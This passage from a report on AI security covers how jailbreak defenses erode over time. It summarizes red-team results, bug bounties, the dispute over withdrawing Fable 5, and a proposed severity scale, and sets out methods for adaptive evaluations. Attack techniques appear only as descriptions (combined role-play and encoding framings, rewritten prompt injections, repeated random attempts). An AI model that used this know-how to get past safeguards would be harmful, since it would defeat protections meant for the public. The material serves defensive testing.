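The method stops working if the detector starts out too weak or falls too far behind new attacks. When Piet and colleagues began with one week of labeled data and retrained monthly, the detector missed 4.4 percent of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.3 percent, compared with 4.5 percent without any retraining. Retraining only on the half of the data that the detector was least sure about did not help either. Malware researchers got good results from uncertain samples, but they had people label them, whereas this detector was trained on its own predictions.

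Unfamiliar attacks were a bigger problem. Piet and colleagues tested the retrained detector on GCG and AutoDAN, two automated attacks absent from their data. Among attacks that produced harmful replies, it caught 14 percent of those from GCG and 10 percent of those from AutoDAN. If a detector labels such attacks harmless, it will later train on them as harmless examples.

A second system, called active monitoring, caught 79 and 51 percent. If the model's reply is harmful, the system separates the jailbreak's wording from the request and tries that wording with ten other harmful requests, each of a different kind. If the new replies cover at least five kinds of harm, it flags the wording as a jailbreak. Because the system tests what a jailbreak does, its accuracy didn't decline over the ten months. But it missed 4.1 percent of successful jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1 percent, and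 it can act only after the model has produced something harmful.

### How realistic the jailbreak dates are

About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks are simulated traffic. Piet and colleagues took them from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them, and drew ten for each day. The chance of drawing jailbreak i from the m on the site was

P(i) = φᵢ / (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ)

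For half the draws, on average, φᵢ was the jailbreak's net votes, to imitate novices who use whatever is well known. For the other half, it was how fast those votes were rising, to imitate experienced users who follow the latest methods. If the site lists only an old jailbreak with 600 votes that is gaining none and a new one with 200 votes that is gaining 40 a day, the simulated novices choose the new one 25 percent of the time and the simulated experienced users always choose it. The new one therefore makes up 62.5 percent of the day's jailbreaks on average.

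Votes accumulate, so old, popular exploits stay in the simulated traffic for a long time. This may make the drift look slower than it was, and self-labeling depends on slow drift. The 3,000 samples also contain only 76 distinct exploits, each combined with many different harmful requests, so the detector processed the same wording many times. An average miss rate of 5.5 percent could therefore hide a few exploits that nearly always got through.

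Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't try to evade it. People wrote these jailbreaks in 2023 to get past the chatbots of the time, before there was a detector to practice on. The 5.5 percent therefore measures ordinary drift, like the decay of the research detectors for Android malware. The dataset also leaves out jailbreaks spread over several messages and those written for a single request.

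### Expert time to jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, works with companies to attack their safeguards and records how long its experts take to break them. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. The experts found a universal jailbreak for both, meaning one method that works across a wide range of forbidden requests, in this case about biological misuse. Finding one took 10 minutes on the first system and more than 7 hours on the second, about 40 times as long.

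Part of that increase arose because the experts had to develop a new jailbreak for the second system. On the first, they found and applied a weakness that was already public, so the 10 minutes exclude the time someone else took to discover it. A developer who patched one famous jailbreak could raise the time from minutes to hours without making the system much harder to break in other ways. The improvement still matters because it shuts out people who can only copy existing jailbreaks. But an attacker has to put in the 7 hours only once, and can then reuse the method or post it online.

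The comparison also covers only two systems, and only in biology, the subject that companies defend most heavily. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and they were often much easier to find outside biology. Some recent systems still fell to basic public jailbreaks. More capable models weren't reliably safer either. Across the models in a public attack competition, capability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, the head of AISI's red team, attributes robustness to how much a company invests in it. He says attackers and defenders coevolve, with attacks becoming more sophisticated as defenses improve.

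The 2026 figures are hard to compare with the earlier ones. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI's team had obtained hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. That is less than the earlier seven hours, but the subject was different, so it doesn't show that defenses got worse. AISI's attackers have also improved. In February, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When a program does much of the searching, expert hours don't measure the whole effort, and the same defense can look weaker a year later because the attackers have better tools.

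### Old jailbreaks on new models

Some systems don't withstand attacks that are already public. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, for the research organization FAR.AI. The model refused every direct request for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or terrorism. But a jailbreak that had circulated on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked every time, unchanged, and took about 15 minutes of effort. Two attacks that took 45 and 150 minutes succeeded 99.6 percent of the time. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its skill in biology, chemistry and coding.

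A fixed test that included the previous year's jailbreaks would have been enough to find this problem before release, but the model would have scored perfectly on a test that used only direct requests. Struppek and colleagues stress that nobody can patch copies of an open-weight model once people have downloaded them. DeepSeek could still have put a filter in front of its own service, where the researchers ran their attacks.

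The same kind of test shows a very different trend at Anthropic. 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI systems, replayed its catalog of known jailbreaks on three successive models. It found that 130 jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and at least 11 on Fable 5. The Fable 5 count is incomplete because Anthropic suspended access to the model before 0DIN finished testing.

0DIN tested successively newer models against old attacks, which corresponds to testing newer hosts against past parasites in the time-shift table. The fall from 130 to 11 shows that Anthropic had dealt with most of the known attacks, which DeepSeek evidently had not. It doesn't show whether new jailbreaks had become harder to write.

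### The Constitutional Classifiers challenge

In 2025, Anthropic ran a more demanding public test of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that screen both requests and replies. The test concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Before it, 183 active participants in a bug bounty had attacked a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They could use any method to get answers to ten forbidden questions, but Anthropic counted a jailbreak as universal only if the model answered all ten in detail, and nobody achieved that. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed with that criterion, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps.

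From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic opened a version of the test to the public, with eight questions as successive levels. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions. The first person to pass all eight levels did so within six days, using different jailbreaks for different levels. By then, participants had spent an estimated total of 3,700 hours, according to figures reported by The Decoder. Before the challenge closed, a team passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid four teams a total of $55,000.

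The 3,700 hours aren't comparable to AISI's 7 hours because they combine the effort of all participants, including those who made no progress, and don't show how long the winner worked. The average was about 11 hours per participant. The challenge does show how quickly a crowd can put in thousands of hours. The public test also used different questions and a different version of the system from the private one, so the larger crowd may not be the only reason the public test produced a universal jailbreak.

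Anthropic has since changed the classifiers repeatedly. US and British government testers found that false claims in a prompt, such as that a person had already reviewed it, could get past an early version, and Anthropic patched this. They also found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges, and Anthropic responded with a deeper change instead of blocking only that exploit. A successor system followed in January 2026. HackerOne's red-teamers, AISI, FAR.AI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) attacked various versions of it, according to the acknowledgments in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). The 2025 results therefore describe defenses that Anthropic has replaced.

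### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use because of its hacking ability. Fable 5 came with stronger safeguards, including classifiers that route risky requests to the less capable Opus 4.8.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI, private organizations and Anthropic staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its release. None found a universal jailbreak, although Anthropic acknowledged at launch that AISI had made progress toward one in a brief test.

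Much of this testing was adaptive, since people who attack a filter for hours can learn from their failures. One of Anthropic's automated attackers had 400 turns to complete a simple hacking task and could go back and try again whenever the safeguards blocked it. An outside partner also ran a fixed test of 30 public jailbreak techniques on harmful cybersecurity requests, and none worked.

Claims that Fable 5 had been jailbroken appeared almost immediately. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of what looked like forbidden answers. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the restriction on cyberattacks had lasted only days. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic said that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public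 information. It also said that talking the model out of a refusal doesn't disable the classifiers, which run separately.

A report by Amazon's researchers had much larger consequences. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday, June 11, about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called that evening or the next morning. On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was given 90 minutes to do so and received no details of the threat.

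At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the Commerce Department had sent it. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

### The dispute over severity

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It objected that if such a narrow finding justified a recall, no leading developer could release a new model.

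Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had seen the report, largely agreed. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that people defending a system normally ask, and she thought AI models need to answer them.

People on the government's side disagreed. An administration official told Axios that Mythos had set a new threshold, and that officials didn't regard models below it as national security threats. Another source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" and said Anthropic could have avoided the shutdown by fixing the problem or pausing access. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

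Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government for two weeks, then published more details in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Models including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 had found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. This is good evidence that the outputs in the report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere.

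Anthropic says the technique got past the filter only for routine defensive work, but a method that works on easy problems might also work on harder ones. The government had reason to care about that possibility, since the model behind the filter was far better at hacking than the ones Anthropic compared it with.

Anthropic's explanation is that it built in what it calls a safety margin. It sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a user who gets slightly past them still reaches nothing dangerous. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and says that all the jailbreaks reported by the end of June stayed inside it or in a borderline area. The one exploit does not fit this explanation well, because Anthropic's later description of the classifiers lists exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5 should block.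 The safeguard therefore seems to have failed to stop something it was meant to stop, even if the result was of little use to an attacker.

### A scale for jailbreaks

The dispute was hard to resolve partly because the industry had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak. Together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic began drafting one, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Four scores add up to a provisional level:

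- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or tasks the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, reviewers may raise the provisional level but not lower it. For example, they might raise it if a narrow, unreliable jailbreak exposed a critical flaw in widely used software.

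Anthropic illustrates the first score with Log4Shell, a vulnerability from 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it in December 2021 would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it then. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak producing the same output would be rated CJS-0. An attack success rate would count each as one success. A stored jailbreak can therefore become less dangerous over time even if it keeps working.

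By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the capability gain was zero and the finding would be rated CJS-0. Officials who worried about what the technique might enable next would probably have scored it higher. The draft doesn't resolve that disagreement, but it would make clear that the two sides differed over capability gain. The companies proposing it would have their own products rated under it, and Anthropic describes it as an early version that it expects to change.

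### What the 99 percent covers

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99 percent of cases. In a very small fraction of cases, the model may still give information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and considers both extraordinarily strong. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted by the Miami Herald, said the government had worked closely with the company to analyze and approve the model.

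Anthropic trained the classifier to block the behavior described in the report, then found that it blocked the reported technique 99 percent of the time. As with a SpamAssassin rule written for one trick, that score doesn't show how much an attacker would have to change the technique to get through again.

This patch will also block some ordinary work, because the reported technique looked much like ordinary defensive work. Anthropic admits that the new version flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't give the rate. Without that rate, outsiders can't tell how much of the 99 percent comes from recognizing the attack and how much from refusing more requests.

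The thousands of hours of testing before release are better evidence than the 99 percent figure, because those testers could adapt. They found no problem serious enough to stop the release, but Amazon's researchers reported a jailbreak within days of it. The two results are compatible because Anthropic's main finding was that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, and Amazon's was narrow. Willison had pointed out about the 2025 bounty that a system with many smaller vulnerabilities can pass a test that counts only universal jailbreaks. Anthropic had said at launch that it expected people to find narrow ones. Even an adaptive test measures only what its testers were asked to look for, and a government may care about something else.

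### Changes since July

No universal jailbreak of Fable 5 was known when Anthropic redeployed the model. Four weeks later, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had withstood all its attacks, up to an estimated cost of $14,000. Anthropic also opened a HackerOne program for researchers to submit cybersecurity jailbreaks, so it should learn early about more of the attacks that outsiders discover.

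The defense itself has kept changing, sometimes toward less blocking. On August 7, Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards because they were stopping too many harmless questions about lab results, symptoms and similar topics. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports a reduction of about 85 percent in biology requests handed to a weaker model. Attacks that failed in biology tests from June or July need to be run again, because those tests measured a stricter system than the one people have used since.

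Outside testing before release has also become less complete. AISI didn't get to test Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, before its release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The public version, Fable 5.1, has the same underlying model. AISI can still attack a model after release, but by then the public has access before the company can fix what AISI finds.

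## How to design an evaluation that adapts

Each test of Fable 5 covered one version of the model, one kind of attacker and one date, and changing any of these could have changed the result. In an evaluation that adapts, testers vary them on purpose and keep a record of them. They can compare dated attacks with dated defenses, freeze an attacking program instead of a list of attacks, let attackers and defenders update in rounds, or invite people to attack the system continuously.

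### Dated attacks against dated defenses

The biologists' time-shift test works for jailbreaks with few changes. The tester needs saved versions of a defense, attack collections from the same dates, one list of harmful goals and one judge.

1. At each release, save the complete defense, including the model, the system prompt, the filters and their settings.
2. Collect attacks for a fixed period after the release, so that attackers have had equal time to respond to each version.
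3. Run every collection against every version, with the same goals, judge and number of tries.
4. Enter the attack success rates in a table, with one row for each attack date and one column for each version.

The made-up numbers below are percentages of goals achieved.

| | January defense | April defense | July defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| January attacks | 40 | 5 | 12 |
| April attacks | 55 | 38 | 9 |
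| July attacks | 60 | 52 | 36 |

When each version is tested on the attacks of its own time, the rates are 40, 38 and 36 percent, so current attackers do almost as well as before. A developer who tests every release on the January attacks sees only the top row, where the drop from 40 to 5 percent makes the problem look nearly solved. The rise to 12 percent in that row shows that the July version has lost some of the earlier protection. The January column shows what happens to a defense that nobody updates.

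The table also helps separate the attackers' progress from the developer's. Between January and April, the rate for current attacks against the current defense fell by 2 points:

38 − 40 = (55 − 40) + (38 − 55) = 15 − 17

New attacks added 15 points against the old defense, and the update then removed 17. The same change can also be split the other way:

38 − 40 = (5 − 40) + (38 − 5) = −35 + 33

By this calculation, the update lowered the old attacks' success rate by 35 points, and attackers regained 33. The two results differ because the update worked much better against the January attacks than against the April ones. Publishing the whole table lets readers see this.

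FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard*, a public comparison of leading models' safeguards, contains part of such a table. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks on Grok 4.3 and its successor, Grok 4.5. Ten of the attacks an expert selected were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, but none of them worked on Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

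The attack collections are the weak point of this design. People tend to save attacks that worked on the current model, which inflates the success rates where the attacks and the model share a date. A larger team will also find more attacks whether or not the defense got worse. Keeping failed attempts and holding effort constant reduces both problems. Access to old models is a harder problem because companies retire the ones they host. Unless the weights are public, only the developer can fill in the table later.

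### A fixed attacker instead of fixed attacks

A tester can also keep the program that writes the attacks fixed and let the attacks change. The inputs to this test are the program, the language model inside it, its starting attacks, the feedback it receives and its budget.

1. Save all of these under one version number.
2. Start the program afresh against each defense, and also against the system with no defense.
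3. After every query, record which goals the program has achieved.
4. Repeat the whole search several times.

The output is a curve that shows the attack success rate for each budget b:

S(b) = goals achieved within b queries / all goals

The curve also gives the budget needed to break the defense, defined as the smallest b at which S(b) reaches a chosen level, such as 50 percent. If the search ends before S(b) reaches that level, the result is "more than the budget tested".

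AutoDojo, from Ma and colleagues, adapts its attacks for one injection goal at a time, starting from known attacks ranked by how often they succeeded. In each of six rounds, Gemini 3.1 Pro reviews the five best attempts, suggests why injections are failing and writes a new injection. AutoDojo then tests it on every user task in which the agent would read the same text.

Attacks against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 26.0 percent of the time after two rounds, 28.0 percent after six and 30.8 percent after twelve. The success rate rose fairly slowly overall, but in the travel tasks most of the increase came after the sixth round, so testing with the standard number of rounds understated the danger there.

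Ma and colleagues also replaced Gemini with two open-weight DeepSeek models, which reached 26.2 and 24.9 percent. Anyone can keep a copy of these models, whereas Google can change or retire Gemini. Losing two or three points may be worth it for a test that others can repeat years later.

The attacker's success rate fell from 28.0 to 23.4 percent when it was told why each injection had failed and shown PIGuard's scores. It concentrated on getting past the filter and wrote injections that the agent was less likely to follow. The best-informed attacker may therefore not be the strongest, so a tester should run several attackers and report the highest success rate.

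AutoDojo sometimes scores below the fixed attack it starts from. On Gemini 2.5 Flash with no defense, AgentDojo's stock injection succeeded 50.4 percent of the time, compared with 34.7 percent for AutoDojo's injections. The stock injection is a blunt command, which works well when nothing blocks it, whereas AutoDojo tends to write subtler text. AutoDojo's score is also lower because it is not allowed to reuse a starting attack, a rule Ma and colleagues adopted to measure what the new writing adds.

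A real attacker can use either a fixed or an adaptive attack. To estimate risk, a tester should take the higher of the fixed and adaptive results for each injection goal, then average over the goals. Averaging first would hide the goals where the fixed attack worked better.

A developer can train a filter on the frozen attacker's output. Ma and colleagues answer that AutoDojo can run again and look for whatever gets past the new filter. Rerunning it addresses filters that have memorized old injections, but not attacks that the program would never generate, so testers also need to add new attackers from time to time.

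### Fixed attacks as a minimum standard

The AI Security Leaderboard, which FAR.AI launched in July 2026, uses fixed attacks. Timm and colleagues excluded every method that revises its attacks after seeing the target's replies, because running them for thousands of prompts would be too expensive. They wanted to set a minimum standard that any leading model should meet with defenses other companies already use.

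Timm and colleagues assembled 67 building blocks, such as role-play framings and text encodings, mostly from public sources. They adapted the blocks because companies may have patched the originals. The blocks can form more than 100 million combinations, of which they tested 1,000 random ones and 500 built by an experienced red-teamer. They called a combination universal if it worked on at least 75 percent of the 72 requests in one of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

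| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |

Two models resisted the attacks, and two were jailbroken for under $300 each. On Grok 4.5, 77 percent of the expert's combinations were universal, compared with 6 percent of the random ones. The expert hadn't tailored the combinations to any model, so an attacker who did could probably do better.

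The cost figures depend on how the tester calculates them. The $58 is the total spent on random combinations divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who tries combinations one at a time, screens each on eight requests, and confirms the promising ones on about a hundred:

cost ≈ price per query × combinations tried × queries per combination

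This estimate also gives near-duplicate jailbreaks less weight than distinct ones. Across subjects, it ranges from $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and from $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, excluding biology, where random search found nothing. The models stay in the same order, but the order of Grok's subjects changes. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* lists cyber as Grok's cheapest subject, at $24, while this estimate makes it the most expensive of the four.

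The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound. If n random combinations all fail, the share that would work could still be as high as p, where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

at 95 percent confidence. After 1,000 failures, up to 0.3 percent of the combinations might still work. The bound is the same for every model and subject in which random search found nothing, including Grok 4.5 in biology. It therefore reflects how long the testers searched, not how strong a particular defense is, and it applies only to attackers who use the same toolkit in the same way.

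The automated judge probably made the counts too low. In a check against human labels, it missed 23.6 percent of real jailbreaks. If it missed them at the same rate for every combination, a combination would have to work on about 98 percent of requests (0.75/0.764) to reach a measured 75 percent. The check can't show how often the judge misses jailbreaks on the strongest models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, because their samples contained none.

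FAR.AI rightly calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". A failure shows that ordinary, publicly known methods are enough to break a model, but the test doesn't include adaptive attacks, so a model that passes may still be vulnerable to them. GPT-5.5 also had no universal jailbreaks in this test, yet the adaptive attacker in *DARWIN* broke it on most HarmBench requests. The two results are compatible because HarmBench covers subjects that companies defend less heavily, and the *DARWIN* attacker could write a different prompt for each request.

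### A test in rounds

Developers repair their defenses, but a test that freezes the defense doesn't measure how quickly they do it. *Rapid Response* (2024) proposed measuring how well a developer can block new jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. In its benchmark, retraining a filter on such examples substantially reduced the success of both similar and less familiar attacks, with a modest increase in refusals of harmless requests. Generating many variations of each example was important to reducing the attacks' success.

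A fuller test needs an attacker, a defender who may make changes, a set of harmless requests and a time limit for repairs:

1. The attacker searches until it has a confirmed break, and the tester records the effort this took.
2. The defender receives a set number of examples, such as one or five, and updates the defense.
3. The tester runs the reported attack, new variations of it, older attacks and harmless requests against the updated defense.
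4. The attacker resumes its search against the updated defense, and the cycle repeats for a set number of rounds.

A frozen copy of the defense serves as a control and goes through the same rounds. The main measure is recovery time, which runs from the confirmed break until new variations of the attack succeed less often than a chosen limit. Blocking only the reported wording shouldn't count as recovery.

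Recovery time matters together with the time it takes to find the next break. Suppose attackers need B days on average to find a break and the developer needs R days to close it. If there is never more than one break at a time, the defense is open for this share of the time:

R / (R + B)

With B at 20 days and R at 5, the share is 20 percent. Either halving the repair time or doubling the time attackers need lowers it to 11 percent. For the most dangerous subjects, where a single jailbreak may be enough, the time to the first break matters more than this share.

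Public incidents seldom make the recovery time clear. The security company F5's *adversarial tales* reports that the restrictions on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, but that period includes the dispute with the government. A recovery score would need the date when the new classifier first blocked the reported technique and its variations.

Some new defenses update themselves. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that learns from successful attacks without retraining. After a judge model detects a harmful outcome, a language model writes a rule against it, and the agent receives the most relevant rules with each later request.

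They tested the defense on GLM-5.2, an open model, with an adaptive attack called X-Teaming. Over the whole sequence of requests, the attack succeeded 23.4 percent of the time with no defense, 13.4 percent when the defense stopped updating its rules after the first 100 requests, and 9.4 percent when it kept updating them. Rules learned from the first 100 requests therefore accounted for 10 points of the 14-point reduction, and continued learning for the other 4.

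A different attack, AutoDAN-Turbo, succeeded on 98 of 100 requests against undefended DeepSeek V4 Flash, with a median of three attempts. With the defense, it succeeded on 10, with a median of 11.5 attempts. Its first successes there came before the defense had any rules to use.

Learning also lowered the agent's score on harmless tasks in the AgentHarm benchmark, from 66.9 percent without rules to 64.7 percent with a frozen set of rules and 63.1 percent when it kept learning. The judge sometimes mistook a legitimate step for a harmful one, and the resulting rule blocked similar work. Every round of testing therefore needs harmless requests as well as attacks. Le and colleagues tested their own defense and expect it to do worse against attacks unlike those it has seen. They also cite research in which attackers planted harmful entries in an agent's memory, so an independent test should let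 the attacker try that too.

*ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) presents a platform where any attacking program can be tested against any defending program on the same target model. The attacker writes a prompt, and the defender blocks it, allows it or rewrites it. If the defender blocks the prompt, the target still generates a reply. A judge scores this reply, but no one else receives it. The score lets the tester tell whether the blocked attack was dangerous or would have failed anyway. Both programs can use hints from earlier rounds to adapt.

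ACEA also distinguishes what the defender blocks from what the target refuses on its own. In one run of 30 rounds, a minimal defense appeared to have a perfect record, but the target had refused every request and the defense had blocked nothing. The choice of target affected the results more than anything else in the experiments. Against the weakest defense, the attacker won no rounds with one target and 21 of 30 with another.

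ACEA doesn't score recovery time, and its results can vary widely between runs. Shen and colleagues ran one pairing three times and got attack success rates of 20, 0 and 20 percent. If each round had an independent 13 percent chance of success, the average of those rates, a run of 30 rounds would have no successes only about 1 percent of the time. The rounds within a run therefore probably affect one another, as expected when the attacker learns from earlier rounds. Testers need to repeat the whole run because its 30 rounds can't count as 30 separate experiments.

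### Standing challenges and bounties

People still find attacks that programs miss, so some testing should stay open to human testers all year. The organizer provides a copy of the live system, written rules, prizes and staff to check reports. The organizer also logs every attempt, including failed ones, with the date, the system version and the time spent. Staff reproduce each reported jailbreak, rate its severity, and add it to the dated collection for later tests. The useful output is the hours of effort per valid report at each severity level, tracked over time.

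The number of reports is hard to interpret on its own, because reports can stop when the defense improves or when the prize is too small and people lose interest. One check is to include a deliberately weakened copy of the system without telling participants which one it is. If nobody breaks the weak copy either, the lack of reports is little evidence that the real system is secure.

The terms a program sets for researchers also affect how many jailbreaks it records. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, describe inconsistent reporting channels, confidentiality agreements that stop researchers from publishing, and companies that have an incentive to play down what outsiders find. Looking for harmful outputs also breaks the companies' usage policies, and legal protections for security research may not clearly cover it. Gleave leads FAR.AI and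 Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks, so both have a stake in better terms, but their complaints are specific enough to act on. A standing program should give written permission to test, let participants publish after a set delay, and have someone outside the company review severity ratings.

### How to compare scores when the test changes

Evaluators can compare defenses from different years by running the newest attacker against the older defenses too. This answers the main objection to adaptive tests, which is that scores can't be compared across years if the attacker has changed. Suppose version 1 of an attacker succeeds 20 percent of the time against defense A, and a year later version 2 succeeds 28 percent of the time against defense B. Defense B looks worse, but if version 2 succeeds 35 percent of the time against defense A, B is better.

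Testers need to give each attacker a version number, keep the old defenses, and run each new attacker against those defenses. Adding a fixed correction to the old scores won't work, because a stronger attacker doesn't gain equally against every defense. On GPT-4o-mini, switching from the stock injection to AutoDojo raised the attack success rate by 28 points with PIGuard but lowered it by 6 points with no defense.

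A small set of attacks should also stay the same from year to year. Testers can use it to check whether new defenses still stop attacks that earlier ones stopped. They can also run it against an old, unchanged open-weight model, which should get about the same score every time. If it doesn't, the judge or the testing software has changed, and the tester needs to find out how before comparing other results.

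The effect of changing an attack is easier to see when the attacker's goal stays constant. *CODEL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) rewrote 48 AgentDojo injections to look like part of the user's normal work, without changing the attacker's goal, the place of the injection or the tool it targeted. Successful attacks rose from 3 to 10 with MetaSecAlign, from 7 to 16 with PIGuard and from 4 to 26 with TSGuard. Because everything else stayed the same, the rewriting caused the increase.

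### Cost, weak attackers and publication

Testing in stages can greatly reduce the number of prompts needed. Running all 1,500 of FAR.AI's combinations on all 360 requests would take 540,000 prompts per model. Timm and colleagues first ran each combination on 40 requests, eight per subject, and dropped it from any subject where it worked on fewer than four. If a model resists every attack, testing ends after 60,000 prompts. The screening loses few good attacks. If the judge made no mistakes, a combination that works 75 percent of the time would be dropped from a given subject only about 3 percent of the time.

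Trying a second kind of attack can reveal more than extending the first. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven defenses on Vicuna-7B with a search that combines prewritten sentences. The best defense, a guard classifier, cut the attack success rate from 74 to 3 percent. An attacker model that rewrites its own prompts then succeeded 19 percent of the time with one thirtieth of the search's budget.

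The same attack can break different requests on different runs. When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated their search against the undefended model, the correlation between the two sets of broken requests was 0.62, where 1 would mean the sets were identical. A single run therefore misses some requests that the same attacker could break on another run.

A weak attacker makes every defense look good. Even AutoDojo succeeded only 1.8 percent of the time against undefended Claude Haiku 4.5, so it can't be used to test defenses for that model. Before trusting a low attack success rate, the tester should run the attacker against the undefended system and against an old defense known to be weak. If the attacker fails against those too, the test is inconclusive. Shen and colleagues included their minimal defense as a check of this kind.

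Publishing all of a test's details would make it easier to check, but it would also help real attackers and let developers train on its attacks. Ma and colleagues released AutoDojo's code along with a library of injections already optimized against particular models and defenses. FAR.AI left the details of successful jailbreaks out of its public report, showed the full version to the companies first, and offers it on request to governments, developers and established security researchers.

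An attacking program is riskier to release than a list of attacks, because it can write new attacks after developers patch the old ones. For subjects such as biological weapons, FAR.AI's approach seems the better default. Testers can still publish the budgets, curves and error rates. They can also publish a cryptographic hash of the hidden attacks, which is a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. This lets them prove later that they used the same set throughout.

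### What a report should include

Shen and colleagues had to work out from server logs which models had served as targets in their experiments, because ACEA hadn't recorded them. They couldn't name the judge model at all. A complete report would state:

- Access: what the attacker could see, including any filter scores, reasoning or tool calls, and which layers of the defense were on.
- Budget: the queries, money, computing time and expert hours allowed, and the success rate at several points along the way. Any cost of a break should come with its formula.
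- Attacker version: the program, the model inside it, its starting attacks and the judge, with a note of whether the defender could have trained on its earlier output.
- Dates: when the testers collected the attacks, when they ran the test, and which version of the defense they attacked.
- False positive rate: the rate for the complete system at the same settings. Adding up the layers isn't enough. From separate measurements, Alotaibi and Ahmed would have expected their stack of defenses to refuse 60 percent of harmless requests, but it refused 83 percent.
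- Uncertainty: the number of complete runs, the spread between them, and how often the judge disagreed with people.
- Updates allowed: what each side could change during the test, how many examples and how much time the defender had, and whether the final defense went through the old attacks again.

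## Forecasting how fast a defense erodes

A defense that holds up today may fail after more attempts, after more hours of skilled testing, or when attackers get better tools. Each of these needs its own forecast, and some forecasts have much more evidence behind them than others. Researchers have made and checked forecasts for repeated attempts by an unchanging attack. The statistics for forecasting failures over hours of testing are well established in medicine and engineering, but applying them to jailbreaks is mostly a proposal. Researchers have measured a trend as attackers improve, but it is uncertain how well that trend predicts future failures.

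### More attempts by the same attack

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, studied an automated attack that sends random variations of a harmful request until one works, without learning from its failures. They used 159 requests from HarmBench. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model of the time, the attack broke 41 percent of the requests within 100 tries and 78 percent within 10,000. For most models, the attack success rate (ASR) after N tries roughly followed a power law:

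−log(ASR) = a · N^(−b)

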